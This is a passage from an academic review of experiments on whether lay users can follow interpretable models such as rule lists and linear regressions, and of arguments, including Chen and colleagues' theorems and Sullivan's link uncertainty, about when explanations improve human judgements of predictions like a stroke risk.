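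## Whether lay users can follow a readable model, and what following it achieves

Few participants in the experiments on outside information saw how the model reached its predictions. Other researchers have shown people the whole calculation to test whether they can follow it and whether their judgements improve.

### Reading a whole rule list

To find one patient's prediction in a rule list, a reader only has to go down the list until a rule applies. Describing everyone who gets a certain prediction is harder. In *Interpretable Decision Sets*, Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec (2016) tested how well people do this with Bayesian rule lists and with their own format, decision sets. The rules in a decision set have no "else" and no order, so a reader can usually take each one separately. They trained a model of each kind on the same medical records to tell six diseases apart, which produced a list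 of 11 rules and a set of 12.

The participants were 47 students in a data-mining course at Stanford, and each saw only one of the models. In ten true-or-false questions, they read a few facts about an imaginary patient and judged whether these were enough to be sure that the patient had a particular disease. In two more questions, they described in plain language all the patients who had a certain disease according to the rules.

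| | Decision set | Rule list |
|---|---|---|
| True-or-false questions answered correctly | 97% | 82% |
| Average time per true-or-false question | 28 seconds | 36 seconds |
| Correct descriptions | 81% | 17% |
| Average time for a correct description | 113 seconds | 397 seconds |
| Average length of a correct description | 31 words | 121 words |

Students with the rule list often forgot that a rule applies only to patients whom no earlier rule covers. In the stroke list, the third line covers patients who have had a mini-stroke, have no cerebrovascular disorder on record, and are not both over 60 and paralyzed on one side. The patient's relative needs to know this, because any likelihood ratio she uses for the missed tablets has to hold among these patients. If only 17% of descriptions by data-mining students were right, many lay users would probably get theirs wrong too.

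The students' task was harder than hers in one way, because a disease could appear on several lines of their list and they had to combine them all. The comparison also slightly favours decision sets. Some patients match two rules that give different diagnoses, and others match none, so the model needs a tie-break or a default answer. Tie-breaks and defaults decided between 14% and 22% of predictions across the researchers' three datasets, and someone who reads the rules one at a time could misjudge some of those cases.

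Shorter models are easier to read. *How Simple Can It Get?* (2026) tested finance professionals and AI researchers on four compact formulas and rules for loan and fraud decisions. Participants correctly identified how a given condition affected the prediction in 92–100% of responses. The AI researchers said they would rather use point-based scores in 72% of their assessments, compared with 29% for the finance professionals. In *Enhancing the Interpretability of Rule-based Explanations through Information Retrieval* (2025), participants found raw rules harder to interpret than a list of factors with percentages or a chart of the same factors. These were ratings, though, and people can misread a format they rate highly.

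### What slows readers down

A group at Harvard and Google ran two experiments on which kinds of complexity cause difficulty. For *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), Narayanan, Chen and colleagues wrote decision sets about imaginary aliens. Some gave an alien's food preferences in different circumstances, and others gave the right medicines for its symptoms. Participants had to check whether a recommended meal or medicine agreed with the rules. Because the aliens were invented, participants could not draw on prior knowledge.

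Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) repeated this in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* and included two more tasks. In the simulation task, participants worked out a recommendation themselves. The what-if task changed one fact about the alien and asked whether a recommendation would go from right to wrong or the reverse. The table gives the extra time that people who answered correctly took for each addition. The ranges cover the food and medicine versions, and some of the smaller effects were not statistically significant.

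| Addition to the rules | Extra seconds, 2018 | Extra seconds, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 3.3–3.8 | 1.0–1.2 |
| One more item in each recommendation | 1.3–1.7 | 1.6–2.4 |
| One more new concept | 4.6–8.4 | 5.9–6.0 |
| One more repetition of a condition | 2.1–2.4 | 0.9–1.9 |

New concepts slowed people down the most. In one set of rules, for example, "windy" meant that the alien was coughing or checking the news. People were 8 to 15 seconds faster when the rules spelled out such a definition wherever it was needed than when the concept had a name and a line of its own, which the researchers had expected to help. This suggests that a short list can still be slow to read if its terms are unfamiliar. A lay reader of the stroke list has to find out what "transient ischaemic attack" means without the on-screen glossary that the participants had.

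The added complexity had little effect on accuracy, perhaps because the researchers had told people to put accuracy before speed. The type of question had a larger effect. In the two 2019 experiments that varied the length of the rules, the odds of a correct answer to a what-if question were less than a quarter of the odds for a simulation question. The relative would face a what-if question if she found a mistake in the man's record and wanted to know how correcting it would change his risk.

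These results describe people who could already follow the rules fairly well. Narayanan and colleagues recruited 600 online workers and analysed the answers of 452. Lage and colleagues recruited 900 and analysed only 367, because almost all of the others had failed the practice questions. The researchers believe many of them were rushing to get paid. The experiments therefore can't show what share of the public could read such rules if they tried.

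### Four experiments with apartment prices

Following a calculation is useful to the relative only if it helps her judge the prediction. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this in four experiments with 3,800 online workers in the United States. Participants estimated the prices of apartments on the Upper West Side of New York. They all saw the same eight facts about each apartment and, with one exception, the same predicted price.

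The researchers varied only how they presented the model. It used either two features (the number of bathrooms and the floor area) or all eight, and its coefficients were either visible or hidden. A coefficient is the amount the model adds for each unit of a feature, such as $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. Because the model was a linear regression, anyone who could see the coefficients could work out a prediction by multiplying and adding.

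The 1,250 participants in the first experiment practised on ten apartments and learned the true price of each. For each of twelve more apartments, participants who were shown a model guessed what it would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. A separate group had no model.

People who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model were the best at simulating it. But on ordinary apartments, they stayed no closer to its predictions than people who had the eight-feature model with its coefficients hidden. Staying closer would have helped them, since people with a model were less accurate than the model on its own, though more accurate than people without one.

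One possible reason is that people with the two-feature model could see six facts about each apartment that it did not use. The researchers acknowledge that this may have made the model look too simple. But the eight-feature model was hardly more accurate, so the right adjustment to the two-feature model's prediction for an ordinary apartment was usually close to zero.

To test whether people would correct a gross error, the researchers invented the last apartment, a one-bedroom with three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so the second and third raised the predicted price by $700,000, although few buyers would pay that much for them. The apartment had no true price, but people without a model gave lower estimates than people with one. Among people with the model, those who could see its coefficients corrected its prediction less than those who couldn't.

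This result fits poorly with Rudin's argument. The price was implausible because of the number of bedrooms, which the two-feature model did not use. Users could see both the calculation and the number of bedrooms, and most people know that a one-bedroom apartment doesn't need three bathrooms. According to the argument, they should have been well placed to correct the price, but seeing the coefficients made their corrections smaller.

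In a less extreme case, a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, the groups did not differ reliably in how far they moved from the prediction, but people who saw the coefficients made less accurate final estimates.

The second experiment, with 750 new participants, divided the prices by ten to bring them close to typical American ones. The main results were the same, so New York's unfamiliar prices had not caused them.

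### Why visible coefficients made corrections smaller

In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated the prices of all twelve test apartments before they heard that there was a model. They then saw its predictions and could revise their estimates. The researchers measured how far people moved towards the model with a figure called the weight of advice:

$$\text{weight of advice}=\frac{|u_2-u_1|}{|m-u_1|}$$

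Here $u_1$ is the person's first estimate, $u_2$ is the final one and $m$ is the model's prediction. Someone who first says $600,000, sees a prediction of $1,000,000 and settles on $800,000 has given the prediction a weight of 0.5. The average weight was about the same for the visible two-feature model and the hidden eight-feature model. This time, however, people who saw the coefficients corrected the model's predictions for the unusual apartments as well as everyone else.

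The researchers proposed two reasons for the change. The first is information overload. People busy with coefficients may not notice that an apartment is unusual, and estimating its price beforehand makes them look at it properly. The second is anchoring, or staying too close to a number one has already seen. In the first two experiments, people gave their final estimate with their own guess of the model's prediction still on the screen, so those who could simulate the model well were looking at a price that was much too high.

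The fourth experiment partly separated these explanations. It had 800 participants, used only the two-feature model, and dropped the simulation step, so nobody had a guess of their own to anchor on. Half saw a message that pointed out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Among those who did not see it, people with visible coefficients again made smaller corrections, so anchoring on a simulated price can't be the whole explanation. The message led people to make larger corrections, and among those who saw it, the researchers could no longer detect any harm from showing the coefficients.

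This fits information overload, since people learned from the message what they might otherwise have missed. But visible coefficients could also have made the price look justified. A person who sees that each bathroom adds $350,000 has a reason to accept the total, and a prompt to consider the unusual layout could also weaken that reason. Paterakis and colleagues describe user research in which people found rule-based explanations persuasive and often relied more on the predictions that came with them, even when the predictions were wrong.

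The first two experiments also produced further evidence of overload. People who saw all eight coefficients were the worst at simulating the model, strayed furthest from its predictions on ordinary apartments, and made the largest errors in their own estimates. The researchers looked for this pattern only after seeing the results, so it is weaker evidence than their planned tests.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest asking users for their own estimate first, warning them about unusual cases, and hiding the coefficients until someone asks for them. Under the first suggestion, the relative would think about the man's health before looking at the list. It is uncertain whether the list would overload her. A rule list involves less arithmetic than a regression with eight coefficients, and the researchers warn that rule lists might give different results.

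### Permission to adjust

People also have to be willing to use a model before they can combine their own knowledge with its predictions. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* reports a 2025 experiment on whether people are more willing to use a model when they can see how it works, change its predictions, or both. The 280 participants used the weather, the time and the type of day to predict how many bicycles people would rent in a given hour. Their model added up a separate contribution from each of six features and was wrong by about 80 bicycles on average.

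Half of the participants saw graphs of the six contributions, which together show the whole model. The researchers also varied what people could do with the predictions. One group had to choose at the start whether to use the predictions unchanged or work alone. A second group had the same choice but could adjust each prediction by up to 50 bicycles. A third saw every prediction and could change it by any amount.

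Permission to adjust made a clear difference. When people could make changes of up to 50 bicycles, 74% chose the model, compared with 51% when they could make none. The graphs had little effect, since 64% of those who saw them chose the model and 60% of those who didn't. These were the average errors, in bicycles:

| | With graphs | Without graphs |
|---|---|---|
| No changes allowed | 121.6 | 137.0 |
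| Changes of up to 50 | 105.8 | 113.4 |
| Any change allowed | 96.6 | 102.7 |

Errors were lower with the graphs in every row, but the difference was small and could be due to chance. The researchers calculate that they would have needed about 1,300 participants to detect an effect of that size reliably. They also showed the graphs only once, before the predictions began, so some people may have forgotten or ignored them. The experiment therefore does not rule out a modest benefit from readability.

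The researchers' explanation for the results in the table is that more people were willing to use the model, which predicted better than they did, when they could adjust its predictions. Most of these adjustments made the predictions worse. Still, 68 participants beat the model, and 67 of them had access to its predictions, so some people found and corrected its weaknesses. They did so without outside information, because the model used all six facts that they could see.

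### Feeling that one understands

Someone who misreads a model might do little harm if they knew their reading was uncertain, but psychologists have found that people often overestimate how well they understand things. In 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. People think they know how a device or a natural process works until they have to explain it, and then they rate their own knowledge lower.

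Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, looked for the same illusion in people who receive explanations of a model. A random forest predicted whether borrowers would default on a loan, and participants received post-hoc explanations from SHAP, a widely used method. SHAP starts from the average prediction and divides the difference between that and the borrower's prediction among the features. The average predicted risk was 32%, and having three or more dependants lowered one borrower's predicted risk by 7 percentage points.

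The researchers ran one study with 40 people under supervision and another with 107 people online. Participants explored the explanations, wrote down how they thought the model worked, took a test and saw their results. After each stage, they rated their understanding from 1 to 7. The online participants also rated it before seeing any explanations.

The online participants' average rating rose from 4.33 without explanations to 4.75 with them. It hardly changed when they wrote their descriptions or took the test, but fell to 3.64 once they saw their results. They had answered an average of 2.66 of the eight questions correctly, compared with 1.86 expected from guessing. The supervised group averaged only slightly more, 2.85, although they spent much longer on the task. Their ratings fell earlier, from 4.60 to 3.95, when they had to put their understanding into words.

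A seven-line rule list is far easier to simulate than a random forest, so people who read one may judge their understanding of it more accurately. Chromik and colleagues note that people overestimate their understanding of causes more than their understanding of facts or procedures, such as baking. Following a rule list is a procedure, but explaining why missed tablets lead to strokes requires understanding causes, so the relative may judge correctly that she understands the list and still overestimate how well she understands strokes.

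### Reading too much into a model

Readable models can also mislead people. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024), Xuan, Small and colleagues tested 200 people in the United Kingdom, 79% of whom had little or no knowledge of machine learning. Participants saw predictions of the risk of a chronic disease from either a decision tree or a logistic regression, which calculates risk from a weighted sum. Both models were simple enough to read.

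Each participant saw four displays: the model itself, a bar chart of how important each feature was, a map of how the prediction changed with two of the features, and a sentence giving a change that would have led to a different prediction. For each display, one statement could be judged true or false from the information shown, and another went beyond that information, so its correct answer was "cannot infer".

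When participants had the model itself, only 50% judged the first kind of statement correctly, even though the diagram or formula contained everything they needed. The share was similar with the sentence (53%) and higher with the bar chart (68%) and the map (85%). One statement about the tree was that raising a certain person's blood pressure to 130 would change the prediction from low risk to high. To check it, people had to follow the branches with the new value.

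Participants did worse on the statements that went beyond the display. The best result was 39%, for the sentence. The two displays that people understood best were also among those they most often over-interpreted. For example, participants tended to assume that the feature at the top of the tree was the most important, which doesn't follow from its position. A reader of the stroke list could similarly conclude that paralysis matters most because it is on the first line.

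People recognised these limits less often with the tree than with the weighted sum, although they understood the two about equally well. Xuan and colleagues suggest that people draw more unfounded conclusions from a model that looks simple. Among participants who had the model itself or the bar chart, those who over-interpreted it were more confident than those who realised they couldn't tell.

None of the statements was about whether a fact that the model ignores might matter in reality, which is the question the relative faces. But she risks a similar error. A reader can conclude from the list that missed tablets don't affect the prediction, and could easily go on to conclude that they don't affect strokes either.

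### What simulation proves

A person who can simulate a model can calculate its predictions themselves. The relative could work out the stroke prediction twice, once as if the man took his tablets and once as if he didn't. She would get 23.8% both times, which shows that taking the tablets doesn't change the list's prediction. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also mention field workers, who may have to apply a decision rule themselves.

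However, simulating a model correctly does not show that someone knows its subject. Participants in Lage and colleagues' experiments correctly applied rules about the diets and illnesses of fictional aliens, about which there were no facts to know. They could presumably also have applied a list with every stroke risk reversed.

Simulation also does not reliably show whether someone understands the model's reasoning. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), participants predicted an AI system's output from graphs of a measurement over time, and described in their own words what they thought its decisions depended on. The decisions depended on local peaks or troughs. Participants' accuracy in predicting the output did not closely match their ability to name this rule. This may be partly because such a rule is hard to put into words, and because a brief mention of "peaks" could count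 as correct without full understanding.

Being able to simulate a model may even make a user's judgement less independent of it. While preparing their third experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tried a version in which people priced each apartment just before seeing the model's prediction. Those who had seen the two-feature model's coefficients on earlier apartments gave initial estimates closer to its predictions, probably because they had begun to use its values for bathrooms and floor area themselves. This helps when the model is right, but a user who has adopted its value of $350,000 per bathroom will find it harder to notice that a third bathroom isn't worth that much.

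The researchers found that weakness by reading the model and seeing that it gave every extra bathroom the same large value. They then designed apartments that would expose the problem. Half of the participants in the fourth experiment could also see this coefficient, and most of them presumably knew enough about apartments to find it absurd in this case. But the participants were trying to price an apartment, and nobody had asked them to look for faults in the model.

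## The objection that using an explanation requires knowing the task

The designers of the apartment experiments could tell that $350,000 was too much for a third bathroom because they knew something about apartments as well as about the model. In their 2023 paper, Chen and colleagues argue more generally that an explanation taken from a model cannot improve people's decisions unless they already know something about the task. This objection applies to interpretable models too, since a person can follow a model easily and still have no idea whether it is right.

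### The true answer, the model and the user's intuitions

Chen and colleagues describe a prediction task with three functions. For a set of facts $X$ about a case, $f(X)$ is the true answer and $g(X)$ is the model's prediction. The function $z$ marks the model's errors:

$$z(X)=\mathbf{1}[f(X)\neq g(X)]$$

$z$ equals 1 when the prediction $g$ differs from the true answer $f$ and 0 when they match. Suppose the stroke list showed only "no" for everyone whose risk is below 50%. For the man with the mini-stroke, $g$ is "no", $f$ is whether he has a stroke within the year, and $z$ is 1 if he does. This setup is a simplification, because two patients with identical records can have different outcomes, but Chen and colleagues allow for a version with probabilities.

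Users have their own versions of the three functions, which are the answers they would give if asked what the true answer is, what the model predicts, or whether the model is wrong. Chen and colleagues measure understanding by how well users' versions match the real functions.

The users' versions depend partly on $H$, their intuitions about the task. $H$ includes knowledge as well as hunches, and some of it may be false. A doctor's $H$ for prostate cancer might include where the prostate is on a scan and that dark areas can indicate a tumour. General abilities, such as telling apart the colours on a heat map, are not part of $H$.

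How much $H$ contains depends on the kind of task. In an emulation task, such as sorting news articles by topic, people already know the right answer, and developers train the model to reproduce their judgements. In a discovery task, such as detecting fake reviews or predicting re-arrest, people do not fully know how to get from the facts to the answer. Chen and colleagues regard these as two ends of a range. Predicting strokes is close to the discovery end, even for doctors.

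Someone who sees the model's prediction in an emulation task knows at once whether it is wrong. In a discovery task, a person might reject a prediction because she has worked out the answer, or change her answer because she distrusts the prediction. Chen and colleagues point out that researchers cannot tell from the results alone which happened. An experiment in which explanations raise accuracy therefore does not establish that people got better at recognising the model's errors.

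### The theorems and the alien

Chen and colleagues prove two theorems about explanations that come only from the model, for users about whose intuitions they assume nothing:

- If the user can't see the prediction, an explanation can improve her understanding of the model.
- If she can see the prediction, an explanation cannot improve her understanding of the true answer or of the model's errors beyond what the prediction has already done.

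A corollary is that complementary performance is impossible in discovery tasks without some assumption about users' intuitions.

The proof uses a diagram in which arrows show what depends on what. The explanation depends on the model, and no other path connects it to the true answer. It therefore adds no information about the true answer for someone who already has the facts of the case and the model. The proof then assumes that the prediction is already the best answer the model can give, so a user with no intuitions can do no better than follow it, whatever the explanation contains.

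Chen and colleagues illustrate this with an alien who understands no human language and has to sort articles by topic. The model labels an article "sports", and the explanation highlights the word "basketball". The alien learns that the model associates this string of characters with this label. But it doesn't know what basketball or sport is, so it can't tell whether the association makes sense or whether the article is about something else, such as a player's divorce.

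The stroke patient's relative knows something about the task, and the theorems do not show that she knows too little. They prove that some knowledge must come from outside the model, but not how much is enough. $H$ is so broad that it includes almost anything useful a person might know, from a cardiologist's training to the single belief that missing blood-thinning tablets is dangerous.

### Knowing too much and knowing too little

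If the objection is right, people who can already solve the task don't need an explanation to judge a prediction, and everyone else has no way to judge the explanation.

Guo and colleagues (2026) support the first half of the dilemma by proving that an ideal user gains nothing from an explanation. The alien, who knows nothing about the task, gains nothing either. If explanations improve decisions at all, they must do so for people between these two extremes.

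Developers who know the right answers can still use explanations to repair a model. If a model labels an article about a court case as sport, for example, the highlighted word "basketball" can show them why. But their aim is to correct the model rather than to classify the article.

People who can't solve a task can sometimes check a solution. For example, they may be able to confirm a product defect that a machine points out, but the relative can't check a stroke risk by looking at the patient. According to Guo and colleagues, Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argued in 2024 that explanations help with decisions only if they let people check the solution. Guo and colleagues disagree because an explanation can also help people make better use of the facts they have.

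### Partial knowledge

Most users have some of the knowledge they would need to use an explanation. Chen and colleagues describe two kinds of partial knowledge that an explanation can help them apply. The first is relevance, or which facts should matter. Someone who believes that race should not matter in predicting re-arrest has a reason to doubt a prediction that relies on it. The second is mechanism, which in simple cases means whether a fact should raise or lower the prediction. Someone who believes that education makes re-arrest less likely will doubt a model that predicts re-arrest because a person is well educated.

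In *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, Jessica Hullman, one of Guo's co-authors, writes that an explanation lets users compare how the model uses the facts with their own idea of how those facts relate to the answer. How much users gain depends partly on how good their own idea is.

The relative could make this comparison for only a few lines of the stroke list. She would expect older people to have more strokes, and the last two lines match that expectation, with a risk of 4.6% for people aged 70 or under and 8.7% for those over 70. She probably has no view on whether a narrowed carotid artery should mean a risk of 15.8% or 40%.

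Partial knowledge can also be wrong. Chen and colleagues give the example of a model that detects fake hotel reviews and treats the word "Chicago" as important. They first use it to illustrate relevance, since people would think a city's name has nothing to do with honesty. But they later explain that the word is informative in this dataset. Online workers wrote the fake reviews about Chicago hotels, and people who invent a visit tend to leave out specific details such as the street or neighbourhood. A user who followed her reasonable intuition and rejected every prediction based on "Chicago" could lower her accuracy.

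Even a sound intuition may be too weak to justify overriding a prediction. Chen and colleagues reason that explanations can lead to complementary performance if users' doubts are correlated with the model's errors. For yes-or-no answers, that correlation isn't enough. Like the judge who overrides the re-arrest list, a user who reverses the predictions she doubts reduces errors only if she is right more than half the time. Suppose a model makes 1,000 predictions and gets 200 wrong. A user finds 100 of the explanations suspicious, and the model is wrong in 40 of those cases, which is twice its usual rate. If she reverses all 100 predictions, she corrects 40 errors and introduces 60, so the total rises to 220.

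If a user were giving a probability, she could act on a doubt too weak to justify rejecting the prediction by adjusting the probability slightly. The objection is therefore most damaging when users can only accept or reject a prediction.

### The assumptions behind the proof

Chen and colleagues assume that the explanation comes only from the model. Most current methods work this way, but explanations can also draw on other sources, and they recommend adding information about the truth or the model's errors. In the hotel example, the explanation could include a note that the model is right 90% of the time when "Chicago" is an important feature. Even the alien could then trust those predictions more than others with a worse record.

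Rule lists suit such notes because they sort people into a few groups. The stroke list has seven lines, so its developers could test it on new patients and print the observed stroke rate beside each line. The relative could then compare the predicted 23.8% with the rate among new patients in the same group, without knowing what causes strokes.

The assumption that the prediction is already the model's best answer matters most when the screen shows only a label. With a 50% cut-off, the stroke list's best answer is "no" for both a patient with a 47.8% risk and one with a 4.6% risk. A user who sees only the label can't tell that the first answer is much more likely to be wrong. About 48 in 100 patients at the higher risk would have a stroke, compared with about 5 in 100 at the lower.

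Suppose the alien could send 100 of these 200 patients to a specialist. If it saw only the labels, it would have to choose at random, and on average about 26 of those it sent would later have strokes. If it saw the risks, it would send everyone at 47.8%, and about 48 of them would have strokes. Seeing the risk instead of only the label can therefore improve the alien's knowledge of the model's errors, whether or not the model is readable. This doesn't refute the theorem, because one can count the risk itself as the prediction, and then the rules add nothing for the alien. Hullman remarks that researchers often leave such measures of uncertainty out of explainable AI, although these measures give users direct information about the truth.

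The theorems also describe the most that users could gain if they processed all the information rationally. Real people may gain less, as the participants who saw the apartment model's coefficients did. They may also gain in a way the proof leaves out, because people who know nothing about a task do not always follow the model. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions, and a user with no relevant knowledge follows 70% of its predictions and reverses the rest at random. She will be right 62% of the time. If an explanation persuades her to follow 90%, her accuracy rises to 74%, although she has learned nothing about the task. Such persuasion can raise her accuracy no higher than the model's 80%, so the corollary about complementary performance still holds.

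Guo and colleagues describe users who know something about the task but use that knowledge imperfectly. Some have only a vague impression of the facts, like a doctor who has skimmed a long record. Others form sensible beliefs but then choose carelessly. An explanation can help the first group if they can relate it to the outcome more easily than they can the full record. They still need to know roughly what the highlighted facts imply, so they also belong to the middle ground.

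Finally, the theorems concern one case at a time, but in an appendix Chen and colleagues consider people who see many predictions. Developers who see one error may not know whether it is worth fixing, but after seeing many they can judge how far the fault extends. In discovery tasks, users can gradually learn how the model behaves, but without intuitions of their own they can't outperform it. Someone who memorised and trusted the stroke list could predict strokes about as well as the list does, but no better.

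That limit disappears if users also see what happens to people afterwards. The clerk with the care-home records learned about the model's errors this way and didn't need an explanation.

### When the user has a fact that the model lacks

In Chen and colleagues' framework, the person and the model have the same facts about each case, but the stroke patient's relative knows one fact the model doesn't. That gives her an advantage even if she finds no mistake in the model's reasoning, since the list may be perfectly accurate for the patients on its third line as a group.

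She still needs some task knowledge. If the alien learned that the patient had missed his tablets, it wouldn't know whether to raise the risk, lower it or leave it alone. But she only has to know what missed tablets imply for patients like this one, and can leave the effect of the mini-stroke to the model.

In this situation, an explanation that comes only from the model can improve her answer. Suppose she knows that missed tablets have a likelihood ratio of 2 among patients on the third line. The correct risk is 23.8% if the model's prediction already accounts for the missed tablets, and 38.4% if it doesn't. She can tell which is right by reading the list, although the list contains no information about tablets. The theorem allows for this because her knowledge of the ratio is part of $H$. But the explanation helps her by showing an omission, which is different from showing that the model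 relied on the wrong fact or used a fact in the wrong direction.

Some outside information requires even less knowledge of the task. If a specialist who had examined the patient told her that the patient's risk was about 40%, she could use that figure without understanding how the specialist reached it. She would need to know that the specialist was reliable and whether he had already accounted for the patient's missed tablets.

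Chen and colleagues' objection therefore doesn't rule out Rudin's argument when the user has information the model lacks and knows roughly how much that information matters.

### The income experiment

Chen and colleagues also ran an experiment to test how intuitions affect people's use of explanations. In it, 242 adults in the United States judged whether each of eight people earned more or less than $50,000 a year. For each person, participants saw their age and level of education, a prediction, and an explanation that highlighted either age or education. The researchers made up the profiles, predictions and explanations to control how well these fitted people's expectations.

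One group of 136 participants saw the features' real names. The other 106 participants saw only "feature A" and "feature B" with numbers such as 0.85 and 0.13, which was meant to remove any intuitions about the features. This second group agreed with 70.6% of the predictions, while the group that saw the real names agreed with 54.3%.

The researchers describe the higher figure, 70.6%, as over-reliance, but the experiment can't show this because it measured only agreement, not accuracy, and over-reliance means following wrong predictions. By Chen and colleagues' own reasoning, a person with no intuitions should follow the model every time, so 70.6% could equally be too low.

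There are other reasons for caution. Only the group with unnamed features was told that the AI system used a neural network to combine many facts into features A and B, which may have made the system seem more sophisticated. More seriously, the paper's appendix breaks down this group's agreement by type of profile, and those figures average about 45%. If they are correct, people without intuitions agreed with the model less often than the others, the opposite of the reported result.

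The rest of the experiment concerned people who saw the real names. The researchers expected participants to believe that education and age both raise income, and that education matters more. Only 70 of the 136 held all of these beliefs, even though the task was familiar. The figures below appear to come from those 70. Each profile described either a person aged 23 to 26 with a master's degree or a person aged 46 to 49 who had left education after middle school. Someone with the expected beliefs would predict a high income for the graduates and a low one for the others.

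| Prediction | Highlighted feature | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| As expected | Education | 90.7% |
| As expected | Age | 83.6% |
| Opposite | Age | 25.0% |
| Opposite | Education | 22.1% |

The comparison between the first two rows is the most informative because the predictions are the same and only the explanation differs. Highlighting a graduate's youth as the reason for a high income makes little sense to someone who thinks income rises with age. Agreement fell by about seven percentage points, a statistically significant difference. Most of the fall came from the young graduates, for whom agreement dropped from 85.7% to 74.3%.

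So people compared explanations with their beliefs, as the theory requires, but whether the prediction itself matched those beliefs had a far larger effect. When it contradicted them, about three quarters of participants rejected it, and a more coherent explanation made little difference. Someone who ignored the AI system and followed the expected beliefs would have agreed with exactly half of the predictions, close to the 54.3% agreement among all participants who saw the names.

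Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment does not directly confirm their theorems. The experiment also can't show whether the explanations improved anyone's decisions, because the results would look the same if a participant had made a worse decision by rejecting a strange explanation for a correct prediction.

### Evidence that links a model to the world

In a related debate, philosophers ask whether scientists can understand something in the world by using a model they can't read. Emily Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that they can. In her view, the main obstacle is link uncertainty, a lack of evidence connecting the model to the thing it is about.

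Her first example is a model that anyone can follow. The economist Thomas Schelling put two kinds of coin on a checkerboard and moved any coin if fewer than 30% of its neighbours were the same kind. After enough moves, the board was segregated. This showed how mild preferences could divide a city, but someone who had followed every move still wouldn't know whether they had divided a real one. Limited evidence that they do came only years later, from studies of people's actual preferences.

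Sullivan then compares three neural networks that are similarly opaque. One identifies melanoma from photographs, and doctors can learn from it because extensive research already links the appearance of moles to cancer. Another predicts diseases from medical records. Its developers suspected that it did poorly on diabetes without complications because doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups, so having had a test reveals little. Sullivan takes this as a sign that the network partly tracks doctors' decisions instead of the diseases. The third guesses people's sexual orientation from dating-site photographs. Its developers offered it as support for a theory about hormones before birth, but it also picked up grooming and poses, which have nothing to do with that theory. Since the networks are similarly opaque, Sullivan concludes that the difference in what people can learn from them comes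 from the evidence behind them.

On Sullivan's account, as on Chen and colleagues', seeing how the model works is not enough. Chen and colleagues take the missing knowledge to be something the user already has, but Sullivan's link consists of scientific evidence that other people can collect and publish. A leaflet reporting how much missed tablets raise the risk after a mini-stroke would help the relative more than a clearer layout of the list.

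However, link uncertainty is hard to separate from ignorance of the model. To find out whether the disease network tracks illnesses or doctors' decisions, someone has to learn which features it relies on. In later work, Sullivan accepts that the higher-level features behind a model's decisions matter, though not its inner details. A short rule list shows those features directly, so readability can help people discover that a link is weak, as it helped Rudin's team with New York's electrical grid.

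In *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, Jensen (2026) objects that Sullivan overstates how much machine-learning models explain. Jensen regards the models as descriptions of patterns that rest on real data, so they are already linked to the world. The obstacle, in Jensen's view, is "mechanism uncertainty", or not knowing what causes the patterns.

The stroke list fits this description well. In the insurance records, about 24% of the patients on the third line had strokes, but the list doesn't explain why. For patients who resemble those in the records, the relative can use the 23.8% without knowing the cause. If she wants to allow for missed tablets, and knows that the tablets prevent clots and that clots cause strokes, she can tell that the figure should be higher. She would need data on patients who missed their tablets to know how much higher.

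## Studies that vary how much people know about the task

If people need task knowledge to use an explanation, explanations should help them mainly on subjects they know something about. The income experiment couldn't test this because it measured only agreement with the model. Other researchers have compared familiar tasks with unfamiliar ones, or given some participants extra knowledge, and most also checked participants' answers against the truth. Nearly all used post-hoc explanations, so their results apply less directly to models that people can read for themselves.

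### Re-arrest and forest cover

Wang and Yin (2021), in *Are Explanations Helpful?*, compared a task that lay people know something about with one that most know little about. In the first, 782 participants predicted whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. In the second, 561 participants predicted whether spruce or fir was the main kind of tree in an area. In a pilot study, 83% of people said they knew more about the first subject.

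Each participant judged 32 cases, answering before and after seeing a model's prediction. One group saw only the prediction. The other four groups each also saw one kind of explanation: how important each feature was, how much each feature contributed to the prediction, similar cases, or a change that would have reversed the prediction (a counterfactual). The researchers checked whether each kind helped people understand the model, recognise when it was uncertain, and follow its prediction when it was right but not when it was wrong. They called this last aim calibrated trust, which on a yes-or-no question is close to a measure of accuracy.

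On the forest task, many of the explanations achieved none of the three aims. Wang and Yin report that feature contributions achieved more of the aims on the re-arrest task, though counterfactuals did not seem to improve calibrated trust. They later extended the work to three experiments and two types of model in *Effects of Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*. Feature contributions still did better on the more familiar task, even with a complex model.

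This fits the objection, but the two tasks differ in more than familiarity. Participants reported their own knowledge, and nobody checked whether those reports were accurate. The forest experiment was also smaller, which makes real effects harder to detect. The objection doesn't fully explain the result, because a person could in principle learn how a model works without knowing anything about trees. Task knowledge may also make explanations easier to follow.

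### Familiar and unfamiliar numerals

Ford and Keane (2022), in *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, made a closer comparison by giving the same people a familiar and an unfamiliar version of one task. Their 96 participants, all native English speakers, checked a neural network's readings of handwritten digits, some in Arabic numerals and some in Kannada, a script from southern India. After seeing a standard form of each numeral, participants judged 21 readings in each script, nine of them wrong. Each reading came with three similar images from the training data as an explanation.

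| | Arabic numerals | Kannada numerals |
|---|---|---|
| Correct readings that people recognised as correct | almost 100% | 90% |
| Wrong readings that people recognised as wrong | 77% | 43% |
| Average helpfulness rating for explanations of wrong readings (out of 5) | 3.5 | 3.7 |

Familiarity clearly improved accuracy, mainly by helping people find the model's errors. People did not seem to notice how many errors they were missing in Kannada. They spent about as long on the wrong Kannada readings as on the wrong Arabic ones, found the explanations about as helpful, and trusted the system no less. Everyone saw explanations, so we can't tell from this experiment whether they helped in either script.

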